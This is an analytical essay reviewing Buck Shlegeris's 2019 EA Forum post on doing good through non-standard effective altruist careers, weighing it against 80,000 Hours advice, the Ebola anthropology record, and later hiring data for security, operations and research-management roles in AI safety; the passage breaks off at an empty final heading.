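# Buck Shlegeris on doing good through non-standard effective altruist careers

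## The post and the career advice it answered

Buck Shlegeris posted the essay *Thoughts on doing good through non-standard EA career pathways* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 December 2019. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. The essay is about how someone can do an unusual amount of good in a career that the movement's main career advisers do not rank among their top suggestions.

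Shlegeris was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In a question-and-answer session the month before, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described dividing his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. The technical half was mostly unpublished mathematics and the code to go with it. In the other half he interviewed engineers, taught at workshops on AI risk, and managed grants that paid people to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. So he saw a lot of career changes from the employer's side. (He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose history he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt discuss in *The inaugural Redwood Research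 podcast*.)

Shlegeris says he is "not very confident" in the advice, and many of the essay's ideas came from friends who did not want to write them up.

### What 80,000 Hours recommended

The advisers are 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism and is named for the length of a working life. In its annual review for 2018, it described its work as research, free online articles and personal advice, aimed especially at "talented graduates aged 20-35". It advised 217 people one to one that year but reached many more. In a survey of effective altruists, a quarter of those who first got involved in 2018 had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. Many readers of the Forum had therefore seen its list of careers early on.

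That list dates from 2018, when 80,000 Hours published *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. It had two layers. The broad one consisted of five categories: research, government and policy, work at effective nonprofits, applying an unusual strength to a needed niche, and, failing those, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. On top of these 80,000 Hours named ten "priority paths" that excited it most:

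- AI policy and strategy
- technical research in AI safety
- grantmaking on the top problems
- work in effective altruist organisations
- operations management in organisations focused on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism
- research into which global problems deserve priority
- work on biological risks
- expertise on China
- quantitative trading, as a way of earning to give
- the psychology of decision-making

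80,000 Hours warned that its priority paths were extremely competitive, and by 2019 many people had experienced this themselves. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations* (Koehler, 2019) responded to a much-discussed Forum post about how hard it was to get hired at an effective altruist organisation. Arden Koehler, who was about to join 80,000 Hours, thought that readers were treating its advice as a single ranking of all careers and basing their self-respect on how high they placed. Koehler wanted each reader to make a personal list instead, containing only the careers open to that person. In the comments on Shlegeris's question-and-answer session, one reader guessed that 99% of people had little or no chance of succeeding in any priority path. Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours replied that the paths were broader than they looked, and that AI policy, for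 example, included graduate school and many junior jobs.

The niche category was the obvious place to look for anyone whose talents lay elsewhere, and Shlegeris opens his essay by quoting the advice that 80,000 Hours gave under that heading. An option in which a person might excel is usually worth considering, 80,000 Hours argued, partly for its direct impact and even more for the career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that improve later options. This applies with more force inside a community that coordinates, because such a community needs a few experts in each of many subjects. The example was anthropology. 80,000 Hours would not often recommend it, yet in the Ebola crisis anthropologists "played a vital role", since they understood how burial practices might spread the disease and how to change those practices. So the people working on biological risks need at least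 a few anthropologists. (In a later version, *Applying an unusual skill to a needed niche*, 80,000 Hours added that some subjects are hard to connect to any top problem, and that retraining is sometimes better.)

Shlegeris agrees that many people do a lot of good in careers that suit them particularly well. But he worries that it is also easy to follow such a career without helping anyone much, and the passage gives no guidance on how to avoid that.

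### Unusual good and unusual actions

Shlegeris defines a non-standard career as any career outside 80,000 Hours' list of top suggestions, and admits that the label is misleading. The boundary is blurred. Working for an effective altruist organisation was itself a priority path, so a web developer who eventually joins one moves onto the list. The list also changed, and within a year 80,000 Hours had published *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020).

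Shlegeris starts from the premise that someone who wants to do an unusual amount of good probably has to do something unusual. He grants that this is not true by definition, but supports it with the example of charity. Most effective altruists believe that a person can do far more good than most people do simply by giving an affordable but unusually large share of income to the nonprofits that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends.

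The unusual element can come from the job itself. 80,000 Hours picked its top careers because they give a person a lot of leverage over a very important problem, so someone who does AI safety research, or works on biosecurity at the US Centers for Disease Control, may not need to do anything else out of the ordinary. For someone who donates, the unusual element can come from the choice of charity, and almost any career will do. Nobody selected the remaining careers for impact as carefully, so a person who enters one and wants the work itself to do unusual good has to add that element.

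This conclusion is fairly weak, which makes it more plausible. Shlegeris also gives three reasons for leaving the list. A field with few effective altruists may have easier opportunities that nobody has taken. Some people cannot get a recommended job. And the occupation a person is best at is probably not on the list, because the list is short and there are so many occupations. He treats this last reason as a matter of comparative advantage, but comparative advantage depends on how a person's relative strengths compare with those of everyone else who could do the work. A gifted cellist who is also a decent manager may still do more good as a manager. Being best at something off the list is therefore only one reason to consider it.

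Shlegeris writes mainly for people who have a real choice between a recommended career and something else. He mentions people who cannot get a recommended job but largely sets them aside, saying that he cares about them and that different considerations apply to them. This leaves out many of the readers whose frustration Koehler had described.

He sketches four strategies for them. The first is to be unusually flexible, like a good web developer who takes on varied work for small, promising projects. The second is to become an expert in a subject that effective altruists could use, such as the history of social movements, and to work on the parts that would help them most. The third is to choose projects carefully within an ordinary field. His example is a medical researcher who runs projects that would not otherwise happen, either because the researcher has unusual priorities, such as extending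 life or preventing human extinction, or because they have good judgement about what is coming. The fourth is to do so well in one field that the success creates opportunities in others. Most of the essay concerns the first two strategies, which make very different demands on a person's judgement.

### How far behind does an ordinary career start?

Shlegeris suspects that the median operations worker at an effective altruist organisation has more impact than an anthropologist at the 90th percentile of impact, and probably more than one at the 99th.

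Percentiles are ranks, so this does not yet tell anyone how much more good is involved. For that we need to assume a distribution. Suppose that impact among anthropologists is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve: most people sit fairly low and a few reach far above the rest. Set the median anthropologist's impact at 1. Then

impact at percentile *p* = exp(σ × *z*)

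where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which percentile *p* lies above the middle of the bell curve (1.28 for the 90th percentile, 2.33 for the 99th) and σ measures how unequal the field is. With σ = 1, the 90th percentile anthropologist does about 3.6 times as much good as the median one, and the 99th about 10 times. With σ = 1.5 the figures are about 7 and 33. So the same sentence could mean that the typical operations worker does about four times as much good as the typical anthropologist, or more than thirty times as much.

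These numbers are illustrative, since Shlegeris only guesses at ranks and gives no distribution or measurements of impact. But they show that the spread of impact within a field matters a lot to anyone thinking of entering it. If the operations worker does ten times as much good as the median anthropologist, about one anthropologist in a hundred matches that when σ = 1, and about one in sixteen when σ = 1.5. A percentile also describes current anthropologists, few of whom chose their projects by asking what would do the most good. Someone who does choose that way is not a random draw from the field, and Shlegeris in effect advises people to try to be outliers of this kind.

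He worried that a commenter would prove that anthropologists do lots of great work, so he spent what he calls "a wholly unreasonable amount of time" looking into it. The American Anthropological Association's careers page listed nothing he thought was as good as preventing pandemics. Other careers sites rarely mentioned such work, and a textbook he skimmed gave it little emphasis. He reports that in a survey by the association, 12% of respondents with master's degrees in anthropology had jobs in humanitarian work, health or international development.

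The survey was probably the one reported in Fiske, Bennett and colleagues' *The Changing Face of Anthropology* (2010). The sample was not random, since graduates passed the questionnaire on to friends and colleagues. Among 508 respondents with only a master's degree, 66 said they worked in health, 25 in international development and 9 in humanitarian efforts. Respondents could choose more than one field, so the share working in at least one of these three is between 13% and 20%, a little above Shlegeris's figure.

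Even taken at face value, the 12% figure makes the stronger half of his guess hard to support. Suppose the anthropologists in those three fields are also the ones who do the most good, so that they make up the top twelve in every hundred. The 90th percentile anthropologist is then one of the lower-ranked of the twelve. To do more good than the 99th, the median operations worker would have to outdo eleven of the twelve, or nearly every anthropologist in health or aid. That may be true, but a count of job categories cannot show it.

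Shlegeris also found a paper with contrary evidence. Its author called the number of local anthropologists who had worked as partners in malaria control "impressive", and added that most of this work never appeared in medical anthropology journals because the academic field placed a low value on applied research for health programmes. This matters more than a single counterexample would, because if academics look down on applied work, textbooks and perhaps careers pages will tend to under-report it. Those were most of the sources he had consulted.

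### The wishful inference

Shlegeris therefore warns against a particular mistake in reasoning. Someone notices that people can do lots of good in non-standard careers and that what they already want to do is a non-standard career, and concludes that they can do lots of good by doing it. This does not follow, because "non-standard" covers nearly every job, and the fact that some people in such a large group do a great deal of good is very little evidence about any given member. An account of what this person will do differently from others in the same job would support the conclusion.

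Shlegeris says he has no solid evidence that people make this mistake. Stefan Schubert, who commented on the essay within hours, thought he had sometimes seen something like it. He suggested that it happens because effective altruists are told, more or less openly, to move into one of a small number of causes. Some are not attracted to those careers or believe they could not succeed in them, so they feel a painful tension between wanting to do the most good and wanting a career they can live with. The easiest response is to decide that the tension is an illusion and carry on roughly as before. Others who could correct them often keep quiet, because criticising someone's choice of career feels insensitive. Denise Melchin added that this silence also hurts people who are still deciding and would welcome criticism. She often felt unable to trust feedback on her own options, because others preferred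 to be nice.

Schubert was reporting an impression, but it fits what Shlegeris had said a month earlier. Shlegeris thought the movement should probably keep sending simple messages about what talented graduates ought to do, but it made him sad that people who tried and failed then felt bad about themselves, and he did not know what to do about it. Schubert suggested discussing careers in detail and without emotion, and he praised the essay for doing that.

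The essay also won first place in the EA Forum Prize for December 2019, with $750 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Forum. Aaron Gertler, a Forum moderator and one of the five judges, praised Shlegeris for building on a brief remark in someone else's article and for marking where his advice departs from the standard kind. His one complaint was that he wanted more real examples of people in the community who had done a lot of good through unusual careers, which could have supported or undermined the ideas. The complaint is fair, and it is serious for an essay about what works. The essay's best example is the anthropologists of the Ebola crisis, who come from the passage Shlegeris quotes, and nothing there suggests that they chose anthropology to do the most good.

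## Becoming an expert in a field that few effective altruists enter

An effective altruist can become an expert in a subject that hardly anyone else in the movement knows, and then do work that other people in that field would not have done. Nobody tells such a person what to work on, and few colleagues can check whether the choice was sensible. Shlegeris therefore thinks the plan depends on what he calls good judgement, by which he means four abilities:

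- spotting the important questions, so that someone who starts thinking about (say) whether to fund a project soon sees what they need to find out
- having good research intuitions, which means making good quick guesses and noticing when evidence is misleading
- having a good sense of how the world works, what people and organisations will do, and which plans are likely to succeed
- knowing when they are out of their depth, whom to ask for help and whom to trust

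Someone can be strong in one of these and weak in another, and Shlegeris thinks he is good at only some of this himself.

He has some guesses about how to improve. General knowledge seems to help, and so does the history of science, especially accounts written at the time, which show what it is like to be in the middle of a shift. He asks scientists how their field has changed over the last five years and what they expect from the next five, to learn what holds a science back, which might be something as mundane as the price of computers. He thinks he has become stronger by working with people at MIRI, OpenAI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy whose judgement impresses him. He also recommends the Sequences, a series of essays about reasoning on LessWrong, but admits that many people whose judgement impresses him less are big fans of them too. He doesn't claim to have shown that any of these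 habits works, which would be hard to do.

### Why not just hire a historian?

Effective altruists have many questions that an excellent historian could answer. Shlegeris mentions useful work that effective altruists have already done on long-range forecasting, the early growth of new fields, and nuclear policy. In its 2020 list of further career ideas, 80,000 Hours noted that Open Philanthropy had commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it couldn't find much existing research that met its needs.

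But if ordinary historians could do this work, someone could pay them to do it. An effective altruist who trains as a historian therefore has to be unusual in some way that is hard to hire for. They might use unusual methods. Shlegeris wants historians who are sceptical, economically literate, patient about checking facts, willing to use numbers and not attached to their field's standard stories. They might also have an unusual focus, since an outsider to effective altruism may not see which topics matter most to it, or may miss a new kind of historical research that could help with an important question.

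Shlegeris doubts that a normal PhD produces either. Some historians have these qualities, but he doesn't think they are the main ones doctoral programmes try to instil. He also suspects that most people who read 80,000 Hours' advice about unusual strengths and feel tempted to stay in history already want to be historians and fit in well with other historians. He would least expect these people to end up with unusual methods.

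The commenter cole_haus pointed out that quantitative, big-picture history already exists as cliometrics and cliodynamics, though the books had been disappointing. This slightly weakens the argument from methods, since a funder could hire an economic historian. 80,000 Hours also thought an economics PhD was the less risky way into historical research, because it leaves better alternatives. A funder can supply some of the focus too, by choosing the question, as Open Philanthropy did with the history of philanthropy. Shlegeris would presumably reply that effective altruists often struggle to get the people they hire to work in the style they want. I think the case for becoming a historian is strongest when only a specialist could have noticed the question.

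### What anthropologists did about Ebola

Shlegeris applies the same reasoning to anthropology in a parenthesis. He suspects that biosecurity needs some anthropologists, but that no effective altruist motivated by biosecurity should become one. These views are consistent as long as enough anthropologists outside effective altruism are available and willing to help. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which infected almost 30,000 people and killed more than 11,000, is a reasonable test of whether they are.

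Some anthropologists already had relevant experience. Barry Hewlett had done fieldwork during an Ebola outbreak in Gabon in 1996–97 and then joined a World Health Organization (WHO) team in Uganda, according to Washington State University's *WSU tip sheet and story ideas* (2001). Lees, Palmer and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine anthropologists and nine humanitarian workers from the response for *Contested legitimacy for anthropologists involved in medical humanitarian action*, and all the anthropologists already had expertise in the region.

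Eight months into the international response to Ebola in 2014, Abramowitz (2014) wrote in *Ten things that anthropologists can do to fight the West African Ebola* that anthropologists' phones had "stayed startlingly quiet". Most of the anthropologists Lees and colleagues interviewed had spent much of the early epidemic lobbying to join the response. Aid agencies mostly recruited through their European headquarters after crises had broken out, and they deployed very few West African anthropologists, who were more likely to know the local languages and cultures.

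Some anthropologists made a visible difference once agencies let them in. *Engaging ‘communities’* (Wilkinson, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes the work of Julienne Anoko, whom the WHO brought to Guéckédou in Guinea in mid-2014, when residents were resisting the response teams, sometimes violently. The teams had been working through people they took to be community leaders. Anoko spent three days asking residents whom they would trust to speak for them, and found that none of the names that came up most often were on the teams' list. A workshop then brought the trusted people, who came from 26 villages, together with response workers, and resistance eased. Elsewhere, anthropologists explained funerals to epidemiologists, talked angry young men out of attacking soldiers, taught villagers about Ebola, and condensed years of colleagues' research into two-page briefings.

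It is harder to say how much this mattered to the epidemic as a whole. Wilkinson and colleagues give most of the credit for ending it to local people, who changed their own practices on a large scale. Enria and Lees (2022) cite research finding that responders accepted a lot of anthropological advice but often did something else because the advice didn't seem feasible.

Overall the evidence favours Shlegeris. Anthropologists had the relevant expertise, but the agencies were slow to use it. One more anthropologist would have added little, but an official inside the WHO or a large aid agency who knew enough anthropology to call the right people early might have helped a lot. The agencies also seem to have learned from this. When plague broke out in Madagascar in 2017, United Nations bodies soon hired anthropologists with experience of haemorrhagic fevers, according to the Society for Cultural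 Anthropology's *From Ebola to Plague and Beyond*.

Still, "no" effective altruists is too strong. Academic colleagues criticised the two-page briefings, and one of the anthropologists who had worked in the response said that people who only apply anthropology are not really anthropologists. Someone who cared mainly about stopping epidemics would mind this less, and doing applied work despite such disapproval is an unusual method in Shlegeris's sense. We also can't tell from the interviews how large the supply of anthropologists was. Lees and colleagues found their subjects by referral among people who had got in, so they could not count those who tried and failed, or how many more the response could have used.

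### How good does the judgement have to be?

Shlegeris thinks that becoming an expert in a field few effective altruists enter takes pretty good judgement, and he doubts that his own is good enough. He would not be comfortable entering a field where he couldn't get good advice from effective altruists with better judgement than his. He thinks he might improve his judgement if he tried really hard, but that he probably wouldn't succeed. He also thinks these careers need more commitment to effective altruism, and more familiarity with its ideas, than an engineering job at OpenAI.

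Good advice can make up for some of what a person lacks, if they know whom to trust. But it is scarcest in the fields this plan is meant for. Very few effective altruists know, for example, which historical methods suit which questions.

Max Räuker, commenting as MaxRa, asked whether forecasting platforms such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open could help. Users there assign probabilities to future events and later get a score, so they can practise judgement and also show it to others. Räuker had tried one for a couple of months and found it demotivating, because it gave no feedback on the reasoning behind a forecast, only a Brier score. In its simplest form this is the average of

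(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't (lower is better). The score tells forecasters how far off they were but not why.

Shlegeris thought forecasting platforms were pretty good practice for questions about the world that resolve soon. He thought they helped less with long-term predictions, arguments about things like the moral importance of wild animals' suffering or the plausibility of catastrophe from AI, and small practical matters such as how to organise a project. Most of a self-directed expert's decisions are of these last three kinds. A good forecasting record is therefore decent evidence of one part of good judgement, and someone who can't get a good record has probably learned something useful.

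Räuker also wondered whether Shlegeris had set the bar too high, and whether people Shlegeris trusted would agree that he fell below it. Shlegeris replied that he had asked one such person, whose verdict was "good in some ways", but he did not really defend the bar. I think the right bar depends on what else the person could do. Someone with mediocre judgement who turns down a job in AI safety to study history gives up a lot, and much more than someone with no such offer.

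In the first of two comments about time, Siebe Rozendal said that people should learn a skill with its eventual use in mind. Rozendal expects a historian who kept effective altruist topics in view throughout their training to be far more useful than one with the same training who turned to them afterwards, even if both are at the 90th percentile. Good intentions are not enough for this. Rozendal took a master's degree in strategic innovation management with the long-term future in mind, but didn't yet know enough about emerging technology to make the connections. The course also left little freedom to pursue them, because apart from the thesis it consisted of group assignments and exams. A student who wants to follow the advice should look for a programme with room to choose topics.

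Rozendal also said that it may take 10 or 20 years of fairly standard work before someone is in a position to do a lot of good, but had seen many people drift away from the community after two or three. Rozendal suggested that people see themselves as on the way to impact, because believing this may help make it true. This is probably right about motivation, but it conflicts somewhat with Shlegeris's warning about wishful reasoning, since a person who is wrong about their career can also believe for 15 years that they are on the way. They would need some earlier sign that the plan is working, such as research that someone outside their field has used.

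### The engineer and the secure cloud

In one real case Shlegeris describes, an effective altruist who had worked for two years as a software engineer at a respectable technology company was considering a job developing ways to make cloud computing more secure for sensitive computations. Shlegeris thought new methods of secure computation might help reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. He wanted someone to follow the field closely, work out which developments mattered and make friends with its experts.

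He could also imagine the engineer entering the field and not helping at all. They might become absorbed in whichever subproblem their employer gave them, or get a promotion that made them an expert in something else. Neither would feel like failure, and everyone at the company would see the promotion as a success.

He told the engineer that taking the job was a good idea. He doesn't say what the deciding factor was, which is a pity, because the useful things on his list are not what the employer would be paying for. So two people could do this job equally well for five years and differ enormously in how much they helped with AI risk.

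### Four technical specialisms, several years later

Effective altruists proposed several technical subjects around this time as worth entering early, including the engineer's field. Enough years have passed to check whether AI safety employers came to want expertise in them.

The best documented example is information security, which means preventing unauthorized access to information or changes to it. Shlegeris cites Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), as an example of some of his points. Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, expected states and others to try to steal advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. Good candidates had many well-paid offers, and the job was unusual and carried little prestige. Zabel and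 Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 such experts at the time, and that within ten years it would more likely than not exceed 25 and could plausibly exceed 75. They were wary of recommending the path strongly, but thought that anyone who tried it and found no such job would at least have a well-paid profession.

One commenter was not persuaded, having hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The reply was that Open Philanthropy wanted people who could think through new threats, including attacks by states. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that security would become crucial in general but, as 80,000 Hours reported, doubted that it was especially important for AI and biological risks.

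Demand has since grown a great deal. 80,000 Hours made the field a priority path in April 2023, in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed the AI safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Information security was among the main skills for 683 of them, or 18.7%. At six leading AI companies the share was 48.7%, higher than for software engineering or research. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2019 forecast, since they cover three years of adverts, may include repeats, and reflect what 80,000 Hours chose to list. But if even one in nine of the 683 was the kind of role that Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind, the total passes 75. The fallback also remains strong. A headhunter for large companies told The Star (*One job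 that is growing in the AI era*, 2026) that security roles that used to come up once a year now came up every week.

This success weakens the case for effective altruists to train in security themselves. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI security*, advises that people who already have security experience are a much better fit, because they can pick up what they need to know about AI far more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. By Shlegeris's test, security is now a field where one can hire an ordinary expert. The advice also goes against Rozendal's view that people should learn a skill with its use in mind, at least for security. A focus on the worst cases remains scarce among security professionals. A careers mentor warned in *We need non-cybersecurity people too* that an oversupply of security specialists would not be ideal either.

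The prediction for secure computation was that rival AI projects or states might need to prove things to each other, such as how they use their computing power. Zabel and Muehlhauser pointed to cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. Shlegeris's doubts were more about the engineer than the technology. In 2026, 80,000 Hours lists verification among the areas of AI security with the greatest shortage of people, and says that checking how developers train their models relies on cryptography and hardware security.

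The early case for specialising in AI hardware was vaguer. In 2020, 80,000 Hours argued that AI was important and chips were important to AI, so hardware experts would find ways to help even if nobody could yet foresee them. It suggested forecasting AI progress, advising governments on chip exports, supplying safety-minded labs, and helping AI projects prove how much computing power they were using. I found no named critic, but 80,000 Hours admitted that it knew of no research setting out specific strategies, and a prediction that experts will find some way to help is hard to get wrong. The acute demand that 80,000 Hours describes in 2026 is mostly for the last of its four suggestions, including chips that can prove their identity and location, or packaging that reveals tampering.

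Formal verification drew the sharpest objection. It uses programs called proof assistants to prove mathematically that a computer system has some property, such as resistance to a certain attack. 80,000 Hours thought in 2020 that better proof assistants might even help to solve parts of the problem of aligning AI with human aims. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, could not see how. He said the task has two steps: proving that the design of a system has the right properties, and proving that the code matches the design. Formal verification is used for the second step, since mathematicians could at the time do the first far more easily on paper. But Shah struggled to think of a coding bug that would turn an otherwise safe AI against people without anyone noticing in time. He expected people to notice even a reward function with its sign reversed long before the system was dangerous. He granted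 that the skill might be useful for cybersecurity, but thought people with that goal should just become experts in cybersecurity. Someone who had done research in the area replied much later that proofs on paper are wrong fairly often, and that the tools could improve a lot.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours wants formal verification experts for AI security research. So the demand appeared roughly where Shah had conceded it might, and his objection to the alignment argument still stands. But the evidence is thin, as it is for hardware and secure computation. It comes from a single career review by an organisation that had itself proposed two of these subjects, and Zurek's data have no separate category for any of the three.

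Even strong demand doesn't show that the people who entered early did much good. That depends on whether they reached the relevant work, and on what would have happened if someone else had taken the job. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google because of it. Another reader later asked how the move had gone but got no answer in the thread. Jeffrey Ladish, who had commented on a draft of the post, was working on Anthropic's security team by the time he and Lennart Heim wrote a follow-up, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish reached the relevant work, but his case doesn't show how many others tried to and didn't.

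The choice of these four subjects also makes the plan look better than it should. They are all closely related to AI, which has grown enormously, and they are easy to remember now because they became useful. The same 2020 list suggested becoming a specialist on Russia or India, or a historian, a path that 80,000 Hours warned was highly competitive and had room for few people. A fairer test would examine what happened to everyone who entered any of these fields on such advice in 2019 and 2020, including those who have since left.

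## Being good at a widely needed job and easy to hire

Someone who doubts their own judgement can work for people with better judgement. Shlegeris calls this doing good "web developer style". They become excellent at a job that many organisations need, such as web development, operations, management or marketing, and then do it for one that knows what needs doing.

This takes much less judgement than becoming a self-directed expert. A historian working alone has to choose the questions and methods, and may not find out for years whether those choices were sensible. A web developer has a manager who sets the tasks, and quickly finds out when the site breaks. But the developer has to be more flexible than Shlegeris thinks most people are.

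He had noticed these jobs were sometimes surprisingly hard to fill. Ought, a nonprofit AI research lab, still had no engineering team lead, although it had strong endorsements and the movement had many suitable engineers. CEA, LessWrong and OpenAI had also been short of web developers at various times. But an unfilled vacancy doesn't show whether few good people were willing to take the job or the employer turned good people down, and the difference matters a lot to anyone planning a career around such a job.

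### What being easy to hire involves

Shlegeris says a classic failure is for an effective altruist to refuse a job they would be great at. Avoiding this takes savings to live on, a willingness to quit one's current job, and frankness. When a promising organisation offers a role that doesn't appeal to the candidate, he wants both sides to investigate whether some version of it would work. He thinks the candidate should state their objections and ask whether they are missing something, instead of delaying.

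The skills should be useful to many small projects. Expertise in the internal tools Google uses to scale up web applications is valuable to Google, but a project with five staff has neither those tools nor that much traffic. It needs someone who can build a web app quickly and add analytics to show how people use it. A developer with a less impressive employer may therefore be more useful to the project than an equally talented one from Google.

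A small project may also not have enough web development to fill a working week, so Shlegeris advises people to accept jobs that are a bit odd or that mix their specialism with other work.

He guesses that people who can't or won't join speculative, early-stage, ill-defined roles miss "like 75% of the expected impact". If *F* is the expected impact of someone who considers every role, and *S* is that of someone who considers only the established ones, then

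*S* = (1 − 0.75) × *F*, so *F* = 4 × *S*

Willingness alone would multiply a person's expected impact by four. No data support this figure. It is also ambiguous, because expected impact is roughly

chance of getting a useful job × good done in that job

and the factor of four could come from either part. If flexible people do more good mainly because they get more offers, then someone who already has a good offer from an established organisation gains little from being flexible. If early-stage jobs do far more good each, the same person should think about turning the established job down. Shlegeris doesn't say which he means. He does say that refusing such roles is fine, as long as people don't do it by accident.

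The guess also makes the route harder than it first looked. New organisations are harder for an applicant to assess than established ones, because they mostly have a plan rather than a track record. If three quarters of the value depends on being open to new organisations, the developer needs a fair amount of judgement, or at least to know whose endorsement to trust.

### Why not hire outsiders?

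Web developers are common, but Shlegeris gives four reasons why it often doesn't work for organisations to hire them from outside effective altruism. Some of these reasons are better than others.

He says that outsiders are often too risk-averse to join a strange little organisation that might fold after four months. But plenty of people join risky start-ups, often for high pay or a share of the company, so part of the problem is what small nonprofits offer. He also thinks outsiders are less willing to do random tasks, which is his weakest reason, because plenty of office managers and early start-up employees do whatever needs doing, and an advert can say that the job includes varied tasks.

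The argument from trust is stronger. When nobody has time to check someone's work, it helps if that person cares about the result for its own sake. Managers' time does seem scarce. In reply to a Forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026), Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave this as one reason organisations don't hire more people. But a bookkeeper who gets the accounts wrong needs checking however much they care.

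Finally, outsiders may lack context or disrupt a culture in which people openly tell their managers about the weaknesses in their own work. How much context matters depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering AI safety, say in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026) that an experienced professional with no background in AI safety is usually enough for "hard ops", such as finance, law and HR. For "soft ops", such as running a training programme, they want someone who understands the field well enough to spot opportunities that a newcomer would miss. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the research fellowship MATS, likewise says that plenty of operations roles don't require deep commitment to the mission.

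Preferring insiders has drawbacks. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published writing on hiring, describes employers looking for senior operations staff and mostly finding committed juniors or uncommitted seniors. Employers who insist on commitment will tend to get the juniors. In 2026, two people trying to enter the field interviewed staff at AI safety organisations. One interviewee described operations run by people with no operations background, whose work then needed correcting. Another organisation had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety, learned enough within weeks and made a very large difference. These are single cases, but they suggest that employers can overrate knowledge of the field, which is usually quicker to acquire than ten years of management experience.

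### How hard are these jobs to get?

Shlegeris uses operations staff at effective altruist organisations as his benchmark for a standard career, and he thinks most anthropologists have less impact than the median member of that group. He also lists operations staff among his examples of this non-standard route. The two categories therefore overlap, and many people who succeed at being easy to hire end up in a standard career. The non-standard part is the period before they get an offer, and they most need to know how likely that offer is.

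In October 2025 a former technical researcher who had become co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub argued on the Forum that more aspiring researchers should consider jobs such as research management, grantmaking and communications. The researcher estimated that their own move had been at least ten times as good as the alternative. They said that fellowships at GovAI, IAPS, ERA and MATS, which train people for AI safety and policy work, get thousands of applicants per round for fewer than 30 places each, while far fewer people apply to be research or programme managers. One commenter suspected that these jobs were at least as competitive, because they attract everyone who wants to help but has no technical background, and asked for numbers. Another commenter repeated the request, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

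The post was right that research fellowships are very competitive, but the programmes' own figures show that it exaggerated the shortage of places. MATS's *Summer 2025* page gives 98 fellows, more than three times the supposed limit. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists 30, only just too many for the claim to hold. IAPS had twelve fellows in its first programme in 2024, but IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* expects up to 45. "Thousands" of applicants was also a little high for MATS at the time. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, so about 7% of applicants got in. For summer 2026 it counts 2,210, with about 120 offers, or 5%.

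Operations jobs may be harder to get. Kidd puts MATS's hiring rate for them at about 2% of applications, which is lower than the acceptance rate for its fellowship, so the sceptical commenters were right about at least one large employer.

A low hiring rate doesn't settle how competitive a job is for a particular person, however, because

hiring rate = share of applicants who are qualified × chance that a qualified applicant gets the job

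Suppose 300 people apply for one job. If the employer thinks 150 of them could do it, each of those has a 1 in 150 chance. If the employer thinks only three could, each of the three has a 1 in 3 chance, though the overall acceptance rate is the same. Kairos and Constellation report something close to the second case for non-research vacancies, which often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a meaningful grasp of AI safety and general competence. Research vacancies attract dozens of qualified people.

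This would explain why employers report a shortage even though applicants face heavy competition. The evidence is the two organisations' own experience and anecdotes from employers they don't name. They also had a reason to stress the gap, because they were launching a training programme for generalists, people who do varied work for an organisation. They point out that research fellowships train 2,000 to 2,500 people a year and other programmes only about 300, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since by their own count the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The nearly empty shortlists are better evidence, but they depend on how strictly employers define "qualified".

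### Research managers

Research managers keep projects on track and look after the people doing them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls the job a "substantial bottleneck" and says that a good research manager often needn't be a great researcher. Experience as a project manager, people manager or executive coach and some familiarity with the research can be enough. This is very close to Shlegeris's idea of a common skill that an organisation in the right field can direct.

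Many sources claim there is a shortage, but several of them trace back to one person, Kidd. 80,000 Hours was repeating what Kidd had told it, though it added that other leaders said similar things. Zurek warns that the published evidence comes from a handful of sources, with Kidd and MATS prominent among them. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* provides some independent support, listing research and programme managers among the most sought-after staff in AI governance, along with people in operations and communications. MATS is also acting on its own advice. In its *Research Manager* (2026) vacancy, updated in October 2026, it asks for two to five years' experience in any of several kinds of work, including project management and mentoring, and promises rolling hiring for later cohorts.

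A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, recommends the job even to people who want to stay in research. Its author had managed six research groups on a fellowship. The author argues that in about three months a manager sees five projects from the inside, which would take a researcher more than a year, and gets to know five mentors and 15 to 20 junior researchers. The author admits that this isn't a fair comparison. The manager's own research stalls, the work can be emotionally taxing, and someone with no first-author publication should probably get one before trying it. But a three-month contract is a low-commitment way to test an unfamiliar role, at least for someone who can cope with not knowing what comes after it.

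### A web developer tries it

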